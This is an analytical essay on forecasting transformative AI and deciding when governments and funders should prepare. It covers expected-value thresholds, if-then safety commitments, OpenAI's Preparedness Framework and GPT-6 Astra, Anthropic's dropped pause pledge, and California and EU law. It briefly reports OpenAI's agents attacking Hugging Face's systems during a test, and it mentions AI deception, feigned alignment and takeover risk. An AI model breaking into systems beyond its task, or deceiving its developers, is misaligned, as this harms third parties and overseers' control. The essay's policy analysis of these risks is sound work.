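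Forecasters can ask about conditions that are more likely and closer in time, which helps somewhat. For example, if an AI completes most week-long programming jobs by the end of 2027, will software companies employ fewer people two years later? A good record on such questions would show that a forecaster understands how abilities turn into effects, although the step to AGI is much larger. Capability forecasts can be scored separately. In 2025 only 23 per cent of the institute's experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but AI had saturated its hardest tier by September 2026. These experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but their forecasts of its effects might still be good.

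A conditional forecast also describes the worlds in which something happens, which is different from what would result if somebody made it happen. Suppose the economy is equally likely to boom or slump. Growth without AGI would be 3 per cent in a boom and 1 per cent in a slump, and AGI would add 1 point in either case. Companies can raise more money in a boom, so AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in a boom and a 20 per cent chance in a slump. Three-quarters of the worlds with AGI are then booms, compared with only a third of those without it:

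Growth if AGI arrives = 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 per cent

Growth if it doesn't = 0.33 × 3 + 0.67 × 1 = 1.7 per cent

The difference is 1.8 points, but AGI adds only 1 of them. The other 0.8 comes from the boom that helped produce AGI. If AGI were more likely to come out of a wartime arms race, the conditional forecasts could understate its benefits instead.

This matters to anyone using a forecast to choose a policy. As Sarma and colleagues say, an official who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows very little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different investments or diplomatic strategies. But the answers can still fail to show whether an action would help. A government is more likely to ban AI research after a terrible accident, so a forecast for worlds with a ban may look bleak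 even if bans help. It is better to specify how the condition comes about, for instance by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the ban passes, with everything else as they now expect it.

### Which evidence answers which question?

Benchmarks and METR's time horizons are mainly evidence about whether transformative AI will be built, because they measure what AI can do when given a task. Figures on adoption, output and productivity are mainly evidence about how much it would matter.

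Some studies that test AI on work tasks measure its ability rather than its effect on the economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions and had experienced workers judge how well AI did them. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70 per cent of the time by the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 it will do most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time. Because these are real work tasks, the result is better evidence about jobs than a mathematics test. But no employer had to rely on the answers, so the study can't show what firms would do with them.

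Figures from 2026 show how far use and results can lag behind ability. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to answers to the same Census question reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. That figure could hide some progress, since a company whose gain grew from 1 to 10 per cent of profit would count the same in both years.

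Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Someone who measured only coding activity would conclude that AI had nearly tripled programmers' output, even though its effect on downloads might be too small to notice.

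### Are weak effects today evidence about AGI?

Small productivity gains from current AI are some evidence about how much AGI would matter, but weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times as fast, but releases rose by only 30 per cent because everything else took as long as before. That would imply that coding was about 36 per cent of the work, so even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent. But AGI could also decide what to build, test it and answer customers' complaints, so this limit wouldn't apply to it.

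The downloads are more relevant to AGI's effects because people have only so much time to use software, and a more capable programmer can't give them more. Slow purchasing departments, legal duties and customers who want to deal with a human could also outlast today's models, so evidence about them is relevant too.

Anna and Ben would both have predicted most of these figures, though, which makes them a poor way to choose between the two. Suppose someone is undecided about which of them is right about AGI's impact. Ben would have put the chance of weak effects by 2026 at 90 per cent. Anna would have said 80 per cent, because she doesn't think today's AI is anything like AGI. Seeing weak effects should raise the undecided person's confidence in Ben from 50 per cent to:

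0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 per cent

Strong effects would have been more informative. On the same figures, they would have raised confidence in Anna from 50 to 67 per cent, because AGI should be able to do at least as much as the weaker systems before it.

A better test would measure changes in output where AI already does a whole job, with nobody checking or finishing its work. If output rose sharply there but barely changed where people still did the last tenth of the work, that would support Anna's view that gains have been small so far because of the work AI can't yet do. If output barely changed in either case, Ben would have much stronger evidence than he has now.

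## How likely must transformative AI be to justify preparing for it?

A government doesn't have to find out whether Anna or Ben is right before it spends money on preparing for transformative AI. Suppose that preparing costs C, averts a loss L if the AI arrives, and achieves nothing if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the AI arrives, preparing averts p × L on average, so it is worth the money when:

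p > C / L

If C is $1 billion and L is $100 billion, the threshold is 1 per cent. Anna gives AGI a 10 per cent chance, so she expects preparation to avert $10 billion of losses on average. She should support it even though she thinks the money will probably be wasted. Ben thinks AGI is much more likely, at 80 per cent, but thinks the loss would be only $1 billion. He should oppose preparation because he expects it to avert $0.8 billion on average, which is less than it costs.

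Governments already reason like this about other dangers. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

Someone can be sceptical enough to fall below the threshold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would justify spending no more than $400 million to avert the same loss. But their definition of AGI excludes an AI that could do only biotechnology research. 80,000 Hours thinks the risks from such narrow systems could be reason enough to work on AI now. The formula should therefore use the chance of an AI that could cause the loss, which may be much higher than the chance of AGI.

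### When preparation is imperfect

The 1 per cent threshold assumes a programme that always works, has no side effects and can't wait.

| What $1 billion of preparation does about a $100 billion loss | Chance of arrival needed |
|---|---|
| Always averts it | 1% |
| Averts it one time in four | 4% |
| Always averts it, and brings $600 million of other benefits whether or not the AI arrives | 0.4% |
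| Always averts it, but does $1 billion of other harm whether or not the AI arrives | 2% |
| Has a 40% chance of averting it and a 20% chance of doubling it | 5% |
| Always averts it, but would do so just as cheaply later, with a 90% chance of a warning in time | 9% |

Sarma and colleagues give examples of both kinds of side effect. Trained staff and facilities for testing AI would be useful even if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050. But badly designed rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, and could discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost.

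The 5 per cent row adapts an example from Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, in which a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of creating 100 units of benefit. Adding a 20 per cent chance of equally great harm halves the expected benefit, from 40 units to 20. Open Philanthropy calls doubt about whether a policy would help or harm "sign uncertainty", and often drops a goal because of it. For instance, tighter regulation in America and Europe might make AI safer, or might shift its development to countries with lower safety standards. If these two effects were equally likely and equally large, the policy would not be worth paying for, however likely transformative AI was.

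The last row contains the best argument for doing nothing yet. If a warning were certain to come in time, and preparing cost no more later, the government should always wait, because it would then pay only if the AI was really on its way. With a chance w of a timely warning, and no false alarms, it should act now only if:

p > C / ((1 − w) × L + w × C)

Anna's 10 per cent is just above the 9 per cent threshold. If the chance of a timely warning were 50 per cent instead of 90, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent and her decision would be easy. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* identifies the chance of a timely warning as a hidden disagreement in debates about regulation. People who want to wait for evidence assume that it will come well before a catastrophe is possible.

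Waiting can also have drawbacks. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) admits that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it then had to catch up.

### From "it would matter" to "it should be a priority"

A programme can pass the test and still not be the best use of the money. Anna expects about $10 of benefit for each dollar. If a vaccination campaign would bring $20 per dollar, she should fund that first and return to AI if she has money left. Open Philanthropy traditionally required roughly $100 of benefit per dollar, though it was still deciding what to require of work aimed at the long-term future. The $1 billion programme would meet the traditional requirement only if the AI was certain to arrive.

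In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists in London, Garfinkel (2018) argues that AI's importance isn't enough to make it a priority. The usual argument for working on AI is that the long-term future matters most, technology will make it very different, and AI will probably change it more than most technologies. Garfinkel accepts most of these premises but says people also need leverage, meaning that the outcome could go either way, that action now could affect which way it goes, and that the result would last. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution, for example, could have done very little that would predictably improve today's world.

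In the formula, L may be enormous while the chance that preparation works is close to zero. If the $1 billion programme had a 0.5 per cent chance of working, it wouldn't be worth paying for even if transformative AI were certain to arrive.

The example is less discouraging for someone with shorter-term aims. An Englishman who wanted fewer children to work in cotton mills could have campaigned for a factory law, and Parliament eventually passed an effective one in 1833. Garfinkel asks for effects that last for many generations, and few policies on any subject can be relied on to have them.

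He considers several ways work on AI might have such effects. It might prevent a war between great powers, but even a fairly large war might not change the distant future much. It might influence decisions that become permanent, but apart from the major religions he finds few past choices that lasted even for centuries, and people who could make a decision permanent would struggle to know what their descendants would want. It might prevent a disastrous accident, but the published arguments about accidents relied heavily on thought experiments in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than all the others. This last doubt has held up least well, given the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, although that attack came nowhere near derailing civilisation.

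Garfinkel nevertheless favours work on AI. He thinks no other cause offers much assurance of improving the long-term future either, and in 2018 probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on AI safety or governance with that aim. 80,000 Hours now estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, still far fewer than work on climate change.

That growth weakens the argument from neglect. If existing projects will already avert $90 billion of the $100 billion loss, another $1 billion can avert at most the remaining $10 billion, and the threshold rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

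Funders don't think the field is anywhere near that point. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a call for applicants from Coefficient Giving, claims that perhaps most helpful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive too few promising applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes money going unspent because hardly anyone is available to find and vet proposals. Both are recruitment posts, which is a reason to expect them to stress the gaps. If they are right, the field mainly lacks people who can start projects and judge them, and a donor who only adds money will achieve less than the shortage of projects suggests.

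### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

When L is very large, C / L is very small, and critics reasonably ask whether the formula could justify spending money on anything. Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim doesn't believe him, but however low a probability the victim gives the story, the mugger can name a number of deaths large enough to justify paying under the formula.

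The case for preparing doesn't need such numbers. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and even the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 per cent chance. Rosenfeld, in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, argues from outcomes that are "even somewhat plausible", a condition that the mugger's story doesn't meet. (Rosenfeld, who works at Coefficient Giving, isn't a doubter himself. His best guess is that radical change is close.)

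The reply is weaker for a single donor, because what counts is the chance that her money makes the difference. Suppose a $1 million gift would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. That the number is small isn't a good reason to refuse, since a thousand such gifts would lower the chance by one in ten thousand, and refusing each one as too small would lose the whole benefit. But she probably has no evidence that the figure is one in ten million rather than one in ten billion, or that her gift would lower the chance of extinction rather than raise it by as much. If her only answer is that extinction would be very bad, she is reasoning like the mugger's victim.

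Sarma and colleagues raise a more practical version of the objection. Advocates can defend each extra safety investment by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and so can defend almost any level of spending. Applying the formula to each billion separately helps prevent this, provided later billions achieve less than earlier ones.

| Spending | Extra loss averted if the AI arrives | Chance of arrival needed |
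|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $60 billion | 1.7% |
| Second | $30 billion | 3.3% |
| Third | $9 billion | 11% |
| Fourth | $1 billion | 100% |

Anna should pay for only the first $2 billion. If she looked only at the total, she would see $4 billion averting $100 billion, a threshold of 4 per cent, and would wrongly pay for all $4 billion.

### Guessing the size of the loss

Nobody can estimate L with much confidence. Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least robust signals available, partly because experts in different disciplines disagree about them. But Anna doesn't need a precise estimate, because she can use the formula to work out how large L must be to justify preparing. At a 10 per cent chance of arrival and a cost of $1 billion, L must be above $10 billion, and she can be sure that it is while having little idea of the actual figure.

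This doesn't help if her answer depends on an extreme case. Suppose she thinks that AGI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion loss that preparation could avert, and a 99 per cent chance of causing no such loss. L still averages $100 billion, but all of it comes from the 1 per cent case, for which she has the least evidence. If the right figure is 0.05 per cent, L averages only $5 billion and she shouldn't pay.

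The errors may also lean in one direction. Garfinkel warns that AI is unusually fun to talk about and that interest in it had become part of effective altruist culture. People who try to influence the distant future also get very little feedback. He suggests watching for "justification drift", when people's interest in AI stays the same but their reasons for it change. He had noticed some in himself, since he first worried mostly about accidents and later gave more weight to war and instability. He says that changing one's reasons can be a sensible response to evidence. Sceptics can also drift, from "nobody can build it" to "it wouldn't change much", without becoming less sceptical.

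### Harms that AI already causes

People already use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent and to imitate relatives' voices in scams. Critics object that talk about future machines draws money and attention away from these victims.

The return on preventing present harms doesn't depend on whether transformative AI arrives. If $1 billion would prevent $5 billion of present harms, preparing for transformative AI brings as good a return only if the AI has at least a 5 per cent chance of arriving. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent should deal with present harms first, even though 2 per cent is above the original threshold. Counting in dollars may also understate the harms to poor people, who have less money to lose.

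A common reply is that the two kinds of work compete less than they seem to. Open Philanthropy says much of the work it funds deals with more immediate problems in AI governance, and that it funds such work as long as it has a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI. Staff who can test a model for dangerous abilities can probably also test it for unfair treatment of job applicants. And a funder that cares about global catastrophes might well spend its money on pandemics if it gave up on AI.

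The reply works better for money than for attention. A legislature may pass only one major law on AI in several years, and a law about superintelligence may leave out scams. People can also often see within a year or two whether work on present harms is helping, which gives them the feedback that Garfinkel finds missing elsewhere. Preparing may still be worthwhile, but anyone who wants it to come first has to compare it with what the same effort could do for today's victims, as well as clearing the 1 per cent threshold.

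### Should early arrival get extra weight?

Funders also have to divide their efforts between the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon and the possibility that it arrives late. Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 20 per cent chance and late arrival 80 per cent. If a grant aimed at early arrival would do three times as much good in its scenario as a grant aimed at late arrival would in its own, the weights become:

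Early = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

Late = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Early arrival then deserves about 43 per cent of the funder's concern, more than twice its probability.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two common reasons for thinking that early grants do more good. If transformative AI arrives soon, fewer people and governments will have had time to act, so each extra effort will count for more. The risk of an AI takeover would also be higher, because progress would probably be faster and leave less time for safeguards.

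Coefficient Giving's Short Timelines Special Projects team takes on projects that other teams don't cover enough and that seem especially important if transformative AI is close. The funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives as its first reason for urgency that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, potentially within a few years. That is a reason to raise the probability of early arrival, but by itself it doesn't justify giving early arrival more weight than its probability. The team's search for neglected projects comes closer to justifying that extra weight.

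Giving extra weight to early dates is a mistake if they leave too little time for the money to achieve anything. Forethought compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Recruiting school pupils into the field does much less good in the 2027 case, which by late 2026 was only about a year away. Large sums are also hard to spend well at short notice, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. Forethought therefore advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once to concentrate on the earlier dates, and funders on dates closer to 2035. Waiting also gives resources time to grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

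Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the world would go well afterwards. Forethought's two researchers each estimated the value of a future without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

| Full automation of AI research by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2027 figures are lower than those for 2035 mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 figures are lower mainly because authoritarian countries, especially China, would probably have more influence by then. The two researchers differ about fourfold on most of the values, but both rate 2035 highest, 29 and 54 per cent above 2027. Lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by roughly 1.3 to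 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The researchers add that they could easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day, so the figures are a poor guide to which date to choose. They do show that a scenario doesn't rank first just because it is neglected.

The argument for extra weight also becomes weaker as more people accept it. If every funder moved its money to preparing for early arrival, late arrival would become the neglected scenario. And a funder can count urgency twice, by rounding up the chance of early arrival to be safe and then giving that scenario extra weight.

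Anna would need a particularly strong reason to prioritise preparing for early arrival. Suppose that 2 points of her 10 per cent fall within the next five years and the other 8 fall later. To be the better choice, a grant aimed at early arrival would have to do more than four times as much good if AI arrived early as a grant aimed at later arrival would do if AI arrived later.

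## Which policies can wait for evidence, and which cannot?

Anna's and Ben's forecasts are only two of the cases a government has to plan for. AGI could arrive soon or late, and its effects could be large or modest.

| AGI arrives | Its effects | Policies this case favours | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | Large | Safety rules that apply before release, protection of models from theft, emergency income support | Waiting for employment statistics |
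| Soon | Modest (Ben) | Rules for particular uses such as hiring, retraining, help for firms that are slow to adopt AI | Strict limits on development |
| Late | Large (Anna) | Long-term safety research, treaties, new tax and benefit systems | Detailed rules written for today's models |
| Late | Modest | Action against scams and other present harms, ordinary support for science | Any large programme aimed at AGI |

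Acting too late tends to look worse than acting too early. If a dangerous system arrives before the safeguards, everyone will see the failure, as Sarma and colleagues point out. The harm from acting too early is spread out and slow to appear. For instance, a badly written rule might stop companies from using AI to defend their own networks, or discourage developers from publishing their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would leave more power with a few large laboratories. This harm can still be large, so a government can't assume that acting too early is always less harmful than acting too late.

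### Policies that are useful in most cases

A few policies make sense in at least three of the four cases. A government that can measure AI systems' abilities has a better chance of finding out which case it is in. Hospitals and water companies need better protection against hackers even if AI stops improving tomorrow. Checks on who orders synthetic DNA would help against an engineered virus, and faster vaccine development would help against both engineered and natural ones. Officials who understand AI can write better rules and recognise when a rule is unnecessary.

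Sarma and colleagues recommend spending on expertise, testing and international forums because these don't depend on a particular technical design. This spending would still be useful if LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a different kind of model.

These policies may not be enough if AGI arrives soon and has large effects. Some AI company leaders expect human-level AI by 2029 at the latest. If that is right, many of the preparations that Sarma and colleagues describe won't be ready in time, so they advise starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

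### What should each policy wait for?

A policy can safely wait for a sign of trouble if:

Time from the sign to serious harm > time needed to put the policy in place

The evidence that should prompt a policy depends on which stage of AI development or use causes the harm. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, because somebody could steal or misuse it before it goes on sale. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety and security rules to respond to demonstrated capabilities, which requires governments to have access to models before release. Job losses mostly come later, when firms start using AI, so labour policy can respond to changes in employment and wages. Support for research and technical training should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

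Only part of labour policy can wait for evidence, though. A government can delay the payments themselves, but it has to start building the system for making them earlier. Suppose that job losses become obvious two years before they become severe. A government that can raise existing unemployment benefits within three months has plenty of time. If it first has to spend four years creating benefits that workers can keep when they change employers, those benefits will arrive two years after the losses become severe.

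Economists mostly favour policies suited to gradual change. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8 per cent of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI and 37.4 per cent supported a universal basic income. A job guarantee, in which the government offers work to anyone who wants it, had the support of only 13.7 per cent of economists, compared with 57.1 per cent of the public.

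Some evidence supports retraining. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. But those workers had other jobs to move into. If AI took over a large part of office work within a few years, there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

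The survey doesn't show which policies economists would favour if AI progressed rapidly. In that scenario, experts expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. Respondents forecast how each policy would affect growth and the labour force, both overall and in the rapid scenario, but they weren't asked whether they would support it in each scenario. An economist might oppose a job guarantee now because they think rapid progress is unlikely, but still want one if it happened. Asking about support in each scenario would have distinguished these economists from those who think a job guarantee is a bad policy.

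### Commitments that begin with "if"

People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will appear may still agree on what should happen if it does. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes promises that if a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays release or stops development until they are. Companies can make these promises voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

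His main example is an AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the AI would give this novice a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10 per cent, its developer may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help from the released version. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

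Someone who expects this capability next year will expect the commitment to bring in strong safeguards soon. Someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, will expect it to require little more than regular tests. The arithmetic shows why both can accept it. Suppose that testing costs T, the safeguards cost C and they avert a loss L. If the tests always work, the commitment is worth making when:

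p × (L − C) > T

Here p is the chance that the capability appears. Suppose, as Anna believes, that the safeguards cost $1 billion and avert a loss of $100 billion. If p is 10 per cent, as she estimates, she should be willing to pay up to $9.9 billion for tests. Even someone who put p at one in a thousand should pay up to $99 million.

Ben puts the chance at 80 per cent, but he thinks the loss would be only $1 billion, which is no more than the safeguards cost, so he shouldn't pay for any tests. Conditional commitments are therefore much better at settling disagreements about arrival than about impact. Ben might still accept a commitment about weapons, because his doubts are about how much AGI would change companies.

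An observed effect of AI can also trigger a policy. Transformer compares if-then commitments to a blueprint, proposed by several prominent researchers, that would match policy responses to model capabilities or demonstrated harms. A government could use the same method for labour policy, for example by promising higher benefits if unemployment passes 8 per cent.

### How the commitments fail

The test may miss the capability. To test Karnofsky's example properly, researchers would have to let novices try to make and release a real weapon. They can use harmless microbes instead, but that is slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 were simpler, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on easy questions probably couldn't guide a novice through the real work, but once models do well on them, the questions can't be used to rule out that ability. Testers may also fail to find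 the instructions or tools that would bring out a model's full ability.

The trigger may come too late. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so the safeguards become compulsory when tests show a capability is close. This works only if the buffer lasts longer than it takes to build the safeguards.

Finally, the company may withdraw. If the chance of avoiding each of these three failures were 80 per cent, and the failures were independent, the safeguards would be in place when needed only about half the time.

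One objection in a LessWrong discussion, *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, is that relying on a last-minute stop amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. *Retroactive if-then commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions for a pause that people might have set in 2020, such as behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' goals. It concludes that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to do then.

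Sarma and colleagues also observe that AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion. They warn against automatic "trip wires", because thresholds are hard to set in advance and the right response depends on the circumstances. They would instead use capability indicators to decide when to reassess a policy.

Their caution makes sense for a vague trigger. "AI behaves deceptively" could describe a chatbot that bluffs in a game or one that hides a cyberattack, which call for different responses. Their caution is less convincing for a specific and dangerous capability, because a company that waits until the capability appears to decide what to do will be deciding when stopping would cost it the most.

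### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes its cybersecurity commitments conditional on what a model can do. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

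On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The release began two days later.

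The commitment seems to have done some good. OpenAI's tests identified the capability before release, and the company told the public the day after it reached its conclusion. It also accepted the burden of new monitoring, which, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

It is less clear that OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, and the company restarted its largest training run four days before it confirmed the Critical level. The framework may allow this, since it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI decides what counts as suitable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't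 state how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI also seems to have missed its own deadline for updating the framework. It was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and in late October Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version. There is also a dispute about who does the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

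The attack on Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra, shows a more serious weakness. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems before the promise to halt applied to any of its models, because OpenAI hadn't yet designated any of them as Critical. The commitment's effect is also harder to judge because OpenAI's two-week pause in training was partly a response to the attack.

The time for building safeguards was also short. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months before it designated Astra as Critical. A safeguard that took nine months to build would have been about two months late even if work had started in February.

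OpenAI has since added more triggers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. These reviews should help with risks that appear before a model reaches the Critical level, although OpenAI still runs them itself.

### Anthropic's pledge

In 2024 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't otherwise keep its safety promises. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

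Karnofsky had anticipated the problem. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for cases where a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model, and he warned that voluntary promises wouldn't keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception, which lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, remain more careful than the rival, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

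An exception for close races removes much of a pledge's value, because a company is most tempted to skip safeguards when a rival is just behind it and it could lose its lead by pausing. After the change, Anthropic did postpone training its next model by six weeks, but outsiders can no longer count on a pause when a stated condition is met.

Common rules would weaken companies' excuse that their rivals aren't bound. OpenAI has proposed that every company should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass agreed capability limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would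 enforce the limits.

### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and should be wary of restricting who can develop powerful AI. Restrictions are hard to enforce as models get cheaper to train. They also leave a few companies in control, so a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who depends on it. Resilience doesn't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous. An email filter, for example, can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

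GPT-6.1 Terra supports the point about cost. OpenAI released it less than two months after designating Astra as Critical. Terra also meets the Critical threshold, and it costs developers half as much as its predecessor. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI kept Astra's protections on Terra, but another developer that reached the same level might not add any.

People who expect sudden or irreversible harm reply that relying on resilience means assuming society will survive the first incident and learn from it. That assumption is reasonable for scams, because each one does limited damage and banks can improve their defences afterwards. Resilience is a poor plan for an engineered pandemic and would not work against the kind of takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

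Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technology spreads slowly also causes some difficulty for their position. If hospitals take decades to adopt useful technology, they will probably be slow to adopt new defences, while a criminal with a capable model needs nobody's permission to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that attackers face practical obstacles too. Someone with perfect instructions for making a virus still needs materials and equipment, and Karnofsky agrees that strict enough controls on DNA synthesis could stop that person.

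Whether a policy can wait for evidence depends largely on the type of harm it addresses. Karnofsky thinks that conditional commitments suit preventable dangers, and that harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing and reacting to them. OpenAI's framework likewise sets thresholds only for risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Restrictions on development are easiest to justify for those risks, and resilience is usually better for the rest.

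A temporary restriction can also give defenders time. OpenAI at first offered Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to people doing defensive work. The restriction helps mainly if defenders repair the flaws they find before attackers get a similar model.

### What triggers the law?

Two current laws use several different triggers, but neither relies mainly on a direct test of what a model can do.

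| Law | What triggers the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| The same act | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| EU AI Act | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Assess and reduce large-scale risks |
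| The same act | Use in a listed area, such as selecting job applicants | Manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight |

The duties for listed uses have been delayed until December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Developers can calculate computing power before training starts, so a law based on it can apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, after four years a developer could match a model at California's threshold with about an eightieth of the computing power, and the law wouldn't apply. A revenue threshold has a similar weakness, because a small company might eventually be able to build a dangerous model. A law that applies only once a model is in use suits harms such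 as unfair hiring. But it comes too late for an accident inside a laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them.

The California law addresses capability indirectly. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company must follow that framework. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but how much is uncertain because a company can keep its most demanding promises in a separate document. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

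A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the California law took effect.
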